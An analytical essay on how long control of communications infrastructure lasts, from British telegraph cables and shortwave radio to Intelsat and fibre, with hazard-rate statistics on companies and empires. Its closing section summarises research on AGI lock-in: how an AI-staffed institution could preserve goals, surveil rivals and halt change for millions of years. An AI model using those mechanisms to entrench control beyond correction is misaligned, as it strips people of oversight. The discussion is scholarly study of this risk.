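Now suppose somebody can send the message by radio for 4 shillings. The cable company can't charge much more than 4, however many cables it owns and whatever it has agreed with other cable companies. It also loses most of its power to punish the merchant, who no longer has to wait for a ship if the company refuses to serve him.

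The old system can keep working for decades after a competitor arrives. Suppose a cable cost £2 million to lay and costs £50,000 a year to run, plus £130,000 a year in interest and wear. If radio cuts its income from £250,000 a year to £100,000, the owner will keep running it because the income still covers the running costs, but nobody would lay another. *Engineering Wonders of the World*, from around 1910, put the useful life of a cable at 30 to 40 years, so control can fade long before the cables wear out.

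### How Britain came to control the cables

In 1866 a mainly British and American group laid the first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic. *The Transatlantic Telegraphs and the Class of 1866* (Müller, 2010) traces how the group's members came to control submarine telegraphy worldwide. One member, the Manchester cotton merchant John Pender, built up the Eastern Telegraph Company and its associates. Around 1900 these companies owned more than 50,000 miles of cable, about a third of the world's total, and carried some two million messages a year (Müller, *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population*).

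Britain had the factories, ships and capital for sea cables. One London company made two-thirds of the cable laid in the nineteenth century, and ZME Science reports that British firms owned 24 of the world's 30 cable ships in 1896. Capital mattered because a long cable cost about £2 million. Under an act of 1868, the state bought out the private companies that ran the inland telegraph, which freed about £8 million for investors to put into sea cables.

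Trade and empire created demand for telegraph cables. Shipowners used the telegraph to redirect cargo ships between ports as prices changed, and Britain had the largest merchant fleet. The British government wanted to reach its officials overseas and subsidised some of the cables. It also had territory in convenient places to bring them ashore. According to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *The Submarine Telegraphs of the World*, a message from London to Bombay in about 1891 passed through Cornwall, Lisbon, Gibraltar, Malta, Alexandria, Suez and Aden. Britain ruled or occupied all of these places except Lisbon.

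*Communication and empire* (Winseck and Pike, 2008) describes how Pender's companies protected this position with exclusive concessions and cartels. By 1873 they held exclusive rights in South America lasting 25 to 60 years. Their cable to India at first competed with land lines through Russia, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. In 1878 all the land operators except the Ottoman one joined a cartel led by the Eastern company, which gave the British administration in India a reason to steer messages away from the Ottoman lines. Within about 15 years the cartel's share of the traffic grew from 80 to almost 99 per cent.

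### Cutting cables and reading messages

Governments soon used their power over cables in war. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, the United States cut Spain's cables to Cuba. During the Boer War, which began in 1899, British censors controlled the telegraph to southern Africa. Britain therefore learned other people's news in advance, and Ahvenainen (1981), in *The Far Eastern Telegraphs*, notes that other great powers began to consider what they should learn from this.

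On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. According to *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026), Germany largely lost its connection to other continents for the rest of the war. Germany could not easily do the same to Britain. A British defence committee had calculated in 1911 that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate the country.

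Germany still had long-distance radio, but anyone with a receiver could listen to it. Germany also persuaded the United States, then neutral, to carry some of its diplomatic messages on an American line that ran through Britain. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used that line to offer Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers intercepted and deciphered the telegram, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

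### Rival cables and the British share

Foreign companies tried to enter the cable business long before radio threatened it, and most ended up in a cartel. The British-led Anglo-American Telegraph Company, which owned the 1866 cable, took control of two rivals in 1873 and 1876. When a French company opened a line in 1879, Anglo-American cut its prices so far that the newcomer nearly went bankrupt and joined the cartel.

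An American company, Commercial Cable, laid two Atlantic cables in 1885, survived a price war and won half of the traffic. It then agreed with the older cartel on a price of 25 cents a word, or about a shilling. The regular rate had been four shillings in 1872, so customers gained a good deal from competition. But according to Müller, the new rate hardly changed until after the First World War.

Germany wanted a cable to New York through the Azores. Britain refused to cooperate, partly because it didn't want the islands to become a rival hub. In 1900 a German company opened the line in alliance with Commercial Cable. France and the United States also expanded their networks after 1898. Porcellacchia and colleagues likewise find, in data for 1850 to 2025, that countries build more cables when international tension is high, especially countries on poor terms with the dominant power.

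Winseck and Pike think historians have exaggerated this national rivalry. Private companies with investors from several countries ran most of the system, and governments owned less than 20 per cent of it even in 1910. The cartels explain peacetime prices better than national rivalry does. But in 1914 the British navy cut the German Atlantic company's cables despite the company's business ties with foreign firms.

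Estimates of Britain's share differ because they measure different things. The figure for 1921 in the table comes from Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy*.

| Date | British share | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1891 | At most 76% | Length, by owner, including governments | Calculated from History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications |
| 1900 | 65% | Messages that travelled over British-controlled cables | Porcellacchia and colleagues |
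| Until the First World War | About 80% | Cables that were British or British-owned | Ahvenainen |
| 1921 | About 44% | Length, British companies only | Encyclopedia Britannica |

The source for 1891 describes the private companies' cables as "nearly all British", but it also lists more than 20,000 miles owned by American, Danish and French companies. Subtracting these gives the upper limit of 76 per cent for Britain's share. Another count by length gives Britain about two-thirds in 1892, so 80 per cent is probably too high as a share of length. The 1921 figure leaves out government cables, such as the Pacific cable that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand opened in 1902. With these included, the British Empire still had roughly half of the world's cable in the early 1920s.

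Cable length by nationality can also mislead, because companies hid who owned them. The Commercial Pacific Cable Company presented itself as American when it laid a cable across the Pacific, but Winseck and Pike report that the Eastern group and its Danish partner secretly owned three-quarters of the company, in exchange for letting it into the Asian market. In the Atlantic, however, Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, took control of Anglo-American's cables in 1912. Rival cables had already weakened Britain's position, but they had mostly added a few large companies that cooperated with the old ones.

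### Shortwave radio

Guglielmo Marconi received a radio signal across the Atlantic in 1901, and by 1914 radio was becoming a serious rival to cables. But the early long-distance stations used long waves, which required enormous aerials and a lot of power. Few organisations could afford such a station. Most experts thought short waves were useless over long distances, and a 1912 American law left them to amateurs.

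In the early 1920s amateurs discovered that their weak shortwave signals could cross the Atlantic. Short waves bounce off an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere and return to earth thousands of kilometres away. Marconi's company had planned to connect the British Empire with long-wave stations, but in 1924 it agreed instead to build shortwave stations for the British Post Office, with aerials that concentrated the signal into a beam. The service to Canada opened in October 1926, and services to Australia, South Africa and India followed in 1927.

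These stations cost far less than a long cable, and the Post Office charged less for messages than the cable companies did. By early 1928 the companies had lost roughly half their traffic on the routes where they competed with the beam service. Their cables worked as well as before, and their exclusive concessions still kept other cable companies out.

Shortwave helped other countries even more. Two governments could communicate with only a station at each end, without a cable ship or a landing place on British territory. Germany had lost most of its overseas cables under the Treaty of Versailles, but it could reach other continents by radio. By the end of the 1920s people in the Netherlands could telephone the Dutch East Indies, which was impossible over a telegraph cable. When war began in 1939, Britain could no longer isolate Germany by sending one ship to cut its cables.

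Radio dispersed the power to deny access, because each country could run its own stations, but it did much less to protect secrets. The power to listen spread from whoever held the cable to anyone with a good receiver and skilled codebreakers. Britain intercepted and deciphered a great many German radio messages in the Second World War.

Private customers gained less than governments did. After the First World War the four big radio companies, one each from Britain, France, Germany and the United States, formed cartels much as the cable companies had. Winseck and Pike date the end of the radio cartel to the mid-1940s. A German bank in the 1930s could therefore send messages abroad without Britain's consent, but it may not have had several companies competing for its business.

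### The 1929 merger

The governments of Britain, the dominions and India met in London in January 1928 to decide what to do about the beam service. If it kept undercutting the cable companies, the companies might abandon lines that the armed forces wanted to keep for war, because an enemy can intercept radio messages much more easily than cable messages. The conference recommended a merger.

In 1929 a new company, Imperial and International Communications, took over the Eastern group's cables, the government-owned Pacific cable and Marconi's radio services. It also leased the Post Office's beam stations for 25 years. The merger was a way to avoid competition between cables and radio, much as a monopolist might buy a rival's patent.

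This worked only within the empire. The new company couldn't take over stations that belonged to Germany, the Netherlands or the United States, and the Depression reduced the number of messages people sent. By the 1930s the cable business was close to bankruptcy. The company changed its name to Cable and Wireless in 1934, and the British government nationalised it on 1 January 1947.

The Eastern group's shareholders adapted fairly well. They gave up a failing monopoly over cables for a large share in a company that ran both cables and radio. Merchants who sent messages between London and Sydney could choose between two competing services from 1927 to 1929, but then one company ran both.

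The merger couldn't restore the power over foreigners that the cables had once given the British state. Before 1914 much of the world's business and diplomacy passed over British-controlled cables because there was no other fast way to send a message. By the 1930s other governments could avoid them. By the time the state nationalised the cables, owning them gave it much less of that power.

### From the telegraph to the telephone

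The telephone had a very different effect in the United States. Western Union had absorbed its main competitors by 1866, ten years before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. According to a popular but poorly documented story, Bell's backers offered to sell Western Union their patents for $100,000, and the company refused. Western Union soon entered the telephone business itself, with equipment by Elisha Gray and Thomas Edison.

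Bell's company sued Western Union for patent infringement, and the two sides settled in November 1879. Western Union handed over its telephone network in return for a fifth of Bell's telephone rentals over the next 17 years, and Bell agreed to stay out of the telegraph business. Western Union may have thought it had done well, since telephones were then useful only over short distances and the telegraph carried the profitable long-distance messages.

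As telephone lines improved, people increasingly called instead of sending telegrams. Western Union still carried about 200 million telegrams in 1929, half a century after the settlement. But by then the telephone was the more important system, and Bell's successor, AT&T, dominated it.

This was turnover, because one dominant company replaced another. Independent companies entered after Bell's patents expired, but Bell already had the long-distance lines and many of the subscribers people wanted to call. A new technology can destroy one network effect and create another, which favours whoever builds the first large network.

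### Intelsat, private satellites and fibre

Governments initially designed satellite communications to have a single dominant controller. In 1964 the United States and other governments set up Intelsat, an international organisation through which they would jointly own satellites serving the whole world. Its first satellite, launched in 1965, could carry 240 telephone calls at a time, compared with about 40 for a typical telephone cable of the 1950s.

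Intelsat's members were mostly countries whose national telephone monopolies invested in and used it. A member that wanted to support a separate international satellite system had to consult the others about whether that system would do Intelsat significant economic harm. By the early 1980s Intelsat carried most of the world's intercontinental telephone calls and nearly all of its intercontinental television.

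Private satellites were the first challenge. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate systems were in the American national interest, and in 1988 the American company PanAmSat launched its own satellite. PanAmSat was a conventional competitor in the same market. It gave television broadcasters an alternative, but at first it faced restrictions on carrying ordinary telephone calls.

Fibre-optic cables were a substitute for Intelsat's satellites. The first one across the Atlantic opened in December 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls, without the noticeable delay of a call through a satellite 36,000 kilometres above the equator. Many telephone companies, and later internet companies, could buy a share in a cable instead of relying on Intelsat, and most intercontinental calls and data moved to fibre.

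Intelsat became a private company in 2001 and bought PanAmSat in 2006. In July 2025 the European satellite operator SES bought Intelsat. Competition from new entrants ended in mergers, as it had with the Atlantic telegraph cables. But merging satellite companies couldn't restore Intelsat's position of the 1970s, because other firms owned the cables that competed with satellites.

Control over international communication dispersed among companies more than among countries. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of the world's data flows now cross at least one cable that an American company owns or partly owns, up from less than 20 per cent in the early 1990s. The figure for China is 20 to 30 per cent. The measure counts a cable as American even if an American company is only one of several owners, so it is better evidence of opportunities to intercept data than of power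 to cut someone off. In the paper's simulations of an American embargo on one country at a time, the damage is greatest in Central and South America, which have the fewest other cables.

Newer satellites have not made these cables less important either. One modern cable can carry more than 500 terabits per second, while the roughly 7,000 Starlink satellites of 2025 could together carry about 350. A technology that loses traffic to a competitor can also regain it. Radio took traffic from copper telegraph cables in the 1920s, and cables took traffic back from satellites once the cables used glass fiber.

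### When substitution disperses control

Cost explains much of the difference between these cases. Suppose that a hundred governments would each gain £20,000 a year from having their own link to the rest of the world. If the link cost £2 million, none would build one, because the return would be only 1 per cent. If it cost £100,000, the return would be 20 per cent and all of them might. Shortwave lowered the price in this way. The telephone business could also have been cheap to enter, but Bell's patents made it illegal for others to try.

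A competing system also won't weaken the old controller if the old controller buys it. The British cable companies could merge with Marconi because both were under British law and the government approved. They couldn't buy the radio stations that foreign governments had built to avoid British cables. If Western Union had bought Bell's patents in 1876, it would probably have controlled both the telegraph and the telephone. It didn't, so Bell controlled the telephone instead.

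When a substitute depends on the old system, whoever controls the old system can set terms for its use. A telegram sent to Chicago over an Atlantic cable, for example, had to travel the last stretch on an American land line. Western Union used its control of those lines to dictate terms to the British cable companies when it joined their cartel in 1882, and it eventually took over the largest of them. A satellite network that competes with Starlink is in a similar position if it has to buy launches from SpaceX, which owns Starlink.

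A competing system can't weaken control over the old one until somebody invents it, and nobody can schedule that. Even Marconi's company planned to use long wavelengths until amateurs showed that short ones worked. An Australian merchant who resented the Eastern company's prices in the 1870s would have waited about half a century for the beam radio service. He could have lobbied for a second cable in the meantime, but he couldn't have known when radio would offer a cheaper way to send messages overseas.

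Suppose a good substitute for some system has a 2 per cent chance of appearing each year. The average wait is 50 years, but there is a 36 per cent chance of waiting longer than that and a 13 per cent chance of waiting longer than a century. If only one substitute in three is cheap, independent and out of the incumbent's reach, the chance that no such substitute appears within a century rises to about 51 per cent. These figures assume that invention continues at the same pace, which would be impossible at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented essentially all important technologies.

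## How long control has lasted in the historical record

The 2 per cent yearly chance of a substitute was an assumption. Researchers have measured something closer to the loss of control by counting how often companies, empires and states ended. These counts give estimates of the hazard rate, the yearly chance of losing control.

### What a hazard rate implies

If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$, the chance that control lasts at least $t$ years is

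$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If controllers lose control at a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, half lose it within about 69 years. About 37 per cent keep it for a century, but only one in 22,000 keeps it for a thousand years. A lower constant rate delays the loss of control but does not prevent it. At 0.1 per cent a year, 37 per cent keep control for a thousand years, but only one in 22,000 keeps it for ten thousand.

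If the hazard changes over time, the cumulative hazard $\Lambda(t)$, the sum of the yearly rates so far, replaces $\lambda t$ in the formula. Everyone eventually loses control if this sum grows without limit. Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent a year in the first century and halves every century after that. The first century adds 1 to the sum, the second 0.5, the third 0.25, and the total never exceeds 2. The chance of never losing control is $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. Statisticians call this share the cure fraction, as *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains.

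A hazard that falls more slowly doesn't have this effect. For example, a hazard of $1/(100+t)$ also starts at 1 per cent and halves in the first century, but then takes two more centuries to halve again. The chance of lasting $t$ years is $100/(100+t)$, so 10 per cent of controllers last 900 years, 1 per cent last 9,900, and none lasts for ever. The two hazards are similar for the first two centuries, so it would be hard to tell them apart using a record of that length. Lock-in escape velocity, the idea that a controller could become safer fast enough to avoid ever losing control, requires the faster kind of fall.

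### Companies

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. The study counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a commercial database and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

Thousands of the companies were still alive in 2009, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out gave a half-life of only seven years, which is too short because the longest-lived companies are the most likely to be missing. If companies face the same risk of death every year, the usual estimate of that risk is the number of deaths divided by the total years that all the companies lived. If ten companies live 120 years between them and six die, the estimate is 5 per cent a year. If the four survivors account for 60 of those years, leaving them out doubles the estimate to 10 per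 cent.

With the survivors included, three methods gave half-lives of 10 to 12 years. A company's risk of dying hardly depended on its age, and the pattern was similar across industries. Slightly fewer companies than expected died in their first few years on the market, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors.

A constant rate fits these six decades well, but extending it much further is risky. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies faced a hazard of 10 per cent a year, about 4,500 would last a century and none would last two. They note that some Japanese and European companies have lasted for hundreds of years. The calculation is very sensitive to the rate. With a half-life of ten years, which they consider typical, about 98,000 of the 100 million would last a century and 95 would last two.

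Bankruptcy and liquidation accounted for only 8 per cent of the deaths of listed companies, while mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent. A merger may leave control as concentrated as before, or more so. Companies that were larger at birth also tended to live longer, so the figures for all listed companies probably overstate the risk that a large infrastructure company will die.

### Empires and states

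Empires last much longer than companies, but *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) also found that their risk of collapse did not depend on their age. The lifespans of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE closely fitted the exponential curve that a constant hazard produces. The mean lifespan was about 220 years, which implies a hazard of about 0.45 per cent a year. At that constant rate, a surviving empire was as likely to collapse in its 20th year as in its 200th, and about 1 per cent of empires would last a thousand years.

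In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in premodern states, whose risk of ending rose steeply for roughly two centuries and then levelled off. This pattern appeared in both databases they used, one with 324 states and the other with 291 polities, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Possible causes include environmental damage, growing inequality and rulers who take too much from their subjects. Co-author Tim Kohler, an archaeologist, says in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on how well a society is already doing.

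The two studies therefore disagree about the first two centuries, but Arbesman's sample may have been too small to show the rise. If a state's true annual risk of ending climbed steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent over 200 years, about 10 per cent of states would end within 50 years, compared with 20 per cent under Arbesman's constant rate. Among Arbesman's 41 empires, that is a difference between four early endings and eight, which could easily be chance. Among the other study's 324 states, the difference would be between 31 and 65, which is unlikely to be chance.

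More recently, however, Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, examined 168 empires and reached the same conclusion as Arbesman, a result that sample size doesn't explain. The empires' mean lifespan was 298 years and their median was 210, very close to the 207 that a constant hazard predicts. Ciliberti also tested the lifespans against an exponential curve and found no significant departure from it. But he had set the curve's mean to match the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

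The curve fits less well for the longest-lived empires. With a mean lifespan of 298 years, it predicts that fewer than one empire in 800 would last 2,000 years, but two of the 168 lasted about that long: the Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in what is now Iran. Elam's dates are doubtful. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the larger of the two databases that Scheffer and colleagues used. It lists Elam among 30 polities left out because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain.

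Different definitions may explain much of the remaining disagreement. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires are one empire that lasted more than a thousand years, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate entry. Kemp, a co-author of the 2023 study, says that an "end" in his database can be a full collapse, a change of dynasty or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's from republic to empire. He regards the dates as rough expert opinion and wants future versions to use a stricter definition.

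Neither study found that states become safer as they age. In both, the risk of collapse is roughly constant after the first two centuries, which would eventually end every state if it continued. This favours the dissipation thesis for particular controllers, but when an empire falls, another controller may simply replace it. Taagepera, the political scientist who compiled the data Arbesman used, observes that new entities with different names and identities have tended to replace collapsed empires.

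Turnover of this kind can make concentration last much longer than any single controller. Suppose each controller has Arbesman's 0.45 per cent chance of falling each year, but only one fall in five disperses control and the other four produce an equally dominant successor. Concentrated control then has a 0.09 per cent chance of ending each year and a half-life of about 770 years, compared with about 150 for a single controller. Nobody has measured the true fraction of falls that disperse control, though it matters as much for the long run as the lifespan of empires does.

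### How quickly technologies reach other countries

An inventor's lead can also give control. The time technologies take to reach other countries is a rough measure of how long that lead lasts. Economists who studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. A later estimate, based on 31 technologies in 139 countries, was 41 years.

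*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that the gap between countries in their use of a technology shrank by an average of 4 per cent a year, a rate that halves the gap in 17 years. The gap closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

The average lag overstates how long an inventor is the only one with a technology, because that period ends when the first rival catches up. Suppose a technology reaches five other countries after 5, 20, 45, 65 and 90 years. The average lag is 45 years, but the inventor has the technology to itself for only five. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years, though most countries still have no nuclear weapons.

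The lag also understates how long control lasts, because a country can adopt a technology by becoming a customer of whoever controls it. The telegraph reached much of the world over British companies' cables, and each new country that used them increased those companies' power. Comin and Mestieri (2013) report in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in how soon they adopt technologies but widened in how much they use them afterwards. A country with a single telegraph office had adopted the telegraph, even if most of its merchants still relied on the post.

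### Why a falling hazard can mislead

If older controllers lose control less often than young ones, control may become safer with age, or some controllers may have been safer from the start. Suppose 500 controllers each have a 10 per cent chance of losing control each year, another 500 each have a 1 per cent chance, and neither rate changes. The overall rate of loss would still fall over time, because the riskier controllers would tend to lose control sooner, leaving a larger share of safer ones.

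| Year | Left from the 10% group | Left from the 1% group | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 184 | 452 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 68 | 409 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 25 | 370 | 1.6% |

The average hazard falls by more than two-thirds because most of the vulnerable controllers have dropped out, even though no controller has become safer. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who reoffend less often the longer they have been free. Each prisoner's risk might be constant, and the group's rate might fall only because those most likely to reoffend do so early.

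The same problem arises with machines. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) recounts the statistician Frank Proschan's study of the air-conditioning systems of 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. Each aircraft's failures were consistent with a constant rate, but the rates differed between aircraft, so the pooled data gave a falling rate. This was not evidence that the air conditioners had improved with use. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) gives this effect as one reason to separate models of disk drive before interpreting how their failure rates change with age.

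The falling average is still useful for prediction. A controller that has lasted 30 years in the example has a 94 per cent chance of belonging to the safer group, so 1.6 per cent is the right estimate of its risk of losing control next year. The average can't fall below 1 per cent, so every controller in the example eventually loses control. The hint in Sutton's Japanese data that market leaders become safer with time could have the same explanation as the falling average.

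Differences between controllers can also hide ageing. Vaupel and Yashin show that the hazard of a group can rise more slowly than the hazard of any member, because the frailest leave first. The levelling off that Scheffer and colleagues found after two centuries could therefore mean either that old states stop growing more fragile, or that each state keeps growing more fragile but only the toughest remain.

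The rise before the levelling off is harder to explain this way. A mixture of states with constant or falling hazards can't produce a rising overall hazard, so if the data are complete, at least some states became more fragile.

### Which controllers get into the record

The data are incomplete, because a state that fell after five years is less likely to have left records than one that lasted 300. If short-lived states are missing, young states look safer than they were, and the risk of collapse seems to rise with age even if it was constant. Kemp's database may add to this bias, because it includes a state only if its institutions could work without a charismatic ruler. That is a sensible test of statehood, but it could exclude regimes that collapsed when their founders died.

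The company data have a similar gap. Daepp and colleagues start counting when a listed company first reports sales, so businesses that failed before listing never appear. *On the Mortality of Companies* avoids this by following groups of more than 500,000 start-ups from their first year. The listed sample also has almost no company deaths before 1975, probably because the early records left out many companies that had failed. When Daepp and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1975 to 2009, the half-lives changed by less than two years.

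Studying only those who hold control today creates another bias, because long-lived controllers are overrepresented among them. Suppose that each year one controller appears that will last 10 years and another that will last 200. After a few centuries, 10 of the first kind and 200 of the second will exist at any time. About 95 per cent of existing controllers will then be long-lived, although only half of those that appear each year are. Choosing famous examples, such as Venice or the Sound toll, creates the same bias.

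### When control counts as over

Estimates of how long control lasts can differ greatly depending on whether the controller is a ruler, a dynasty or an institution. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. Over the past two millennia, the emperors' dynasties lasted up to about 300 years, according to *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis*. The succession of emperors lasted more than 2,100 years.

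The lifespan of a company or empire is also only a proxy for how long it controlled infrastructure. AT&T lasted about twenty years after losing its long-distance monopoly. The Suez Canal Company lost its canal in 1956 and continued as an investment company. Denmark still exists but no longer collects the Sound toll. Control can also outlast a company, as when Imperial and International Communications took over the Eastern group's cables.

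These examples suggest that the date an organisation ended is often a poor guide to when its control ended. A better dataset would record who could deny access to each system in each year, and would include minor systems as well as famous ones. Without one, individual cases can at least show how much the durations and causes have varied.

### Dated cases

The table is illustrative, not a sample, and leaves out many possible cases. Some of the dates are rough, and several mark when users gained an alternative, even though the old controller continued to operate.

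| Controller and system | Start | End | Years | Main cause of the end | What happened to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Sound toll | About 1429 | 1857 | 428 | Users jointly bought out the toll | Abolished |
| English East India Company, chartered powers to govern | 1600 | 1858 | 258 | Crown took over after a rebellion | Changed hands |
| English East India Company, trade monopoly | 1600 | 1833 | 233 | Parliament opened the trade | Dispersed |
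| Suez Canal Company | 1869 | 1956 | 87 | Nationalisation | Changed hands |
| AT&T, American long-distance calls | 1913 | 1984 | 71 | Antitrust suit | Dispersed |
| British companies, intercontinental telegraph | 1866 | 1927 | 61 | Shortwave radio | Dispersed |
| Western Union, fast messages within the United States | 1866 | 1920s | About 60 | The telephone | Changed hands |
| Standard Oil, American refining | About 1880 | 1911 | 31 | New oilfields, then a court order | Dispersed |
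| Intelsat, intercontinental satellite links | 1965 | 1988 | 23 | Private satellites and fibre-optic cables | Dispersed |
| US government, veto over the internet's root zone | 1998 | 2016 | 18 | Political pressure | Changed hands |
| United States, only working global satellite navigation | Late 1990s | 2011 | About 14 | Russia restored GLONASS | Dispersed |
| United Launch Alliance, American rocket launch | 2006 | 2017 | 11 | SpaceX's reusable rockets | Changed hands |
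| United States, nuclear monopoly | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Soviet bomb | Dispersed |
| SWIFT, cross-border payment messages | 1977 | – | 49 so far | – | – |
| SpaceX, American rocket launch | 2017 | – | 9 so far | – | – |
| ASML, EUV machines in mass production | 2019 | – | 7 so far | – | – |

Control dispersed in seven of the 13 finished cases and changed hands in five. Most of these cases are well known because control ended in a striking way, so the counts don't show that dispersion is more likely than turnover. An average duration would be just as uninformative, and it would be unclear how to count SWIFT, SpaceX and ASML, whose final durations are unknown.

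Several of these durations depend on what counts as control. AT&T's control could be dated from 1879, when Western Union left the telephone business, which would make it 105 years instead of 71. It could also be said to have ended in 1969, when MCI got approval to compete on one route. If competition between cable companies counts as dispersion, the British telegraph companies lost control in 1885, when Commercial Cable opened its Atlantic lines. If control means the power to cut off a foreign government, they kept it until the late 1920s.

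The yearly risk of losing control can also change for reasons unrelated to how long control has lasted, as it probably did with the Sound toll. The price Denmark accepted for giving up the toll is consistent with a risk of 3.5 per cent a year. If the risk had always been that high, the toll would have had about a one in three million chance of lasting 428 years. The risk was probably much lower until the shipping nations jointly opposed the toll.

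## Whether control could become irreversible

The controllers in the table that lost their positions lost them to people they couldn't stop or to technologies they didn't own. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a future controller could remove both dangers. If so, the record of empires, companies and cable monopolies is a poor guide, because it includes no such controller.

### What lock-in means

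Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define lock-in as happening when the long-run outcome for an important feature of the world is notably uncertain before some event, but far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance after it. These are the chances that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so they may differ from anyone's present guess.

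A lock-in can happen before anyone can tell which system will win. Suppose that ten different systems for governing space each have a 10 per cent chance of prevailing, and that after a war two of them have a 49 per cent chance each and the other eight share the remaining 2 per cent. A lock-in also doesn't need a controller. Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a lock-in. They also count the permanent dispersal of control that would result if many independent groups left for space in different directions and nobody could ever coordinate them again.

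The philosopher Toby Ord used a different definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in happens when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this requires specifying who might make the change and what options they have. For example, designers might ensure that an AI system running a canal never wants to admit ships from a certain country. The system could open the gates at any moment, but it won't. This is clearly lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, but debatable under Ord's. They acknowledge as a drawback that their definition treats a rash decision nobody can undo the same way as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a good argument.

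The controller, the technical system and the values that govern its use can each persist without the others. The QWERTY keyboard layout outlasted the early typewriter makers, and it persists without anyone enforcing it. Ten successive governments could control a canal and all want it open to everyone, so the terms of passage would stay the same. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular person or regime survives. This is probably true for the canal's users, since a new government with the old values would treat them as before.

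MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. He regards lock-in as a strong form of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

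Finnveden and colleagues assume that AGI exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that the institution could then pursue almost any goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution they couldn't later change.

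The institution first has to preserve its goal. Written texts do this badly because readers can't question the writers. Readers of the Bible, for example, can't ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understands the goal and can apply it to cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a treaty requires a satellite network to serve every country on equal terms. If a dispute arises 500 years later over a use nobody had imagined, the institution could run a copy of the original mind, describe the dispute and ask for a ruling.

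Computers can store such a mind almost without error by keeping several copies of each digit. If each copy has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and among five about once in 100 million. A meteor that hits a data centre would damage every copy there at once, so the institution would also have to keep copies in distant places and replace any it lost.

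The institution then has to act on the goal. A ruler who depends on human officials and soldiers can lose their support, because they have aims of their own. An institution staffed by AGI could test each system in thousands of simulated crises and inspect its internal workings. But a system's goals might change as it learns about the world. The institution could guard against this by resetting systems often, by having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and by showing several copies the same evidence in different orders to see whether they agree. If certain arguments kept changing the systems' goals, it could stop anyone from investigating them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophical, technological and most other change.

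Finally, a dominant institution has to survive disasters and opponents. Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster will cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, natural disasters would destroy half of all civilisations like ours within about 690,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the main danger from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks the sun for a few years, which AI systems with other sources of energy could survive. A dominant institution could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

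They consider the arguments about storage and about opponents solid, but are less certain of the argument about faithful AI. They are most confident that stability is possible for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long if it accepted complete stagnation. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens, and put the feasibility of such a society at 20 per cent or higher.

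### Whether the four limits would survive

Governments have fallen or changed because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion, according to Finnveden and colleagues. For example, other states destroyed Hitler's intended thousand-year empire after 12 years. Their evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if nobody aged.

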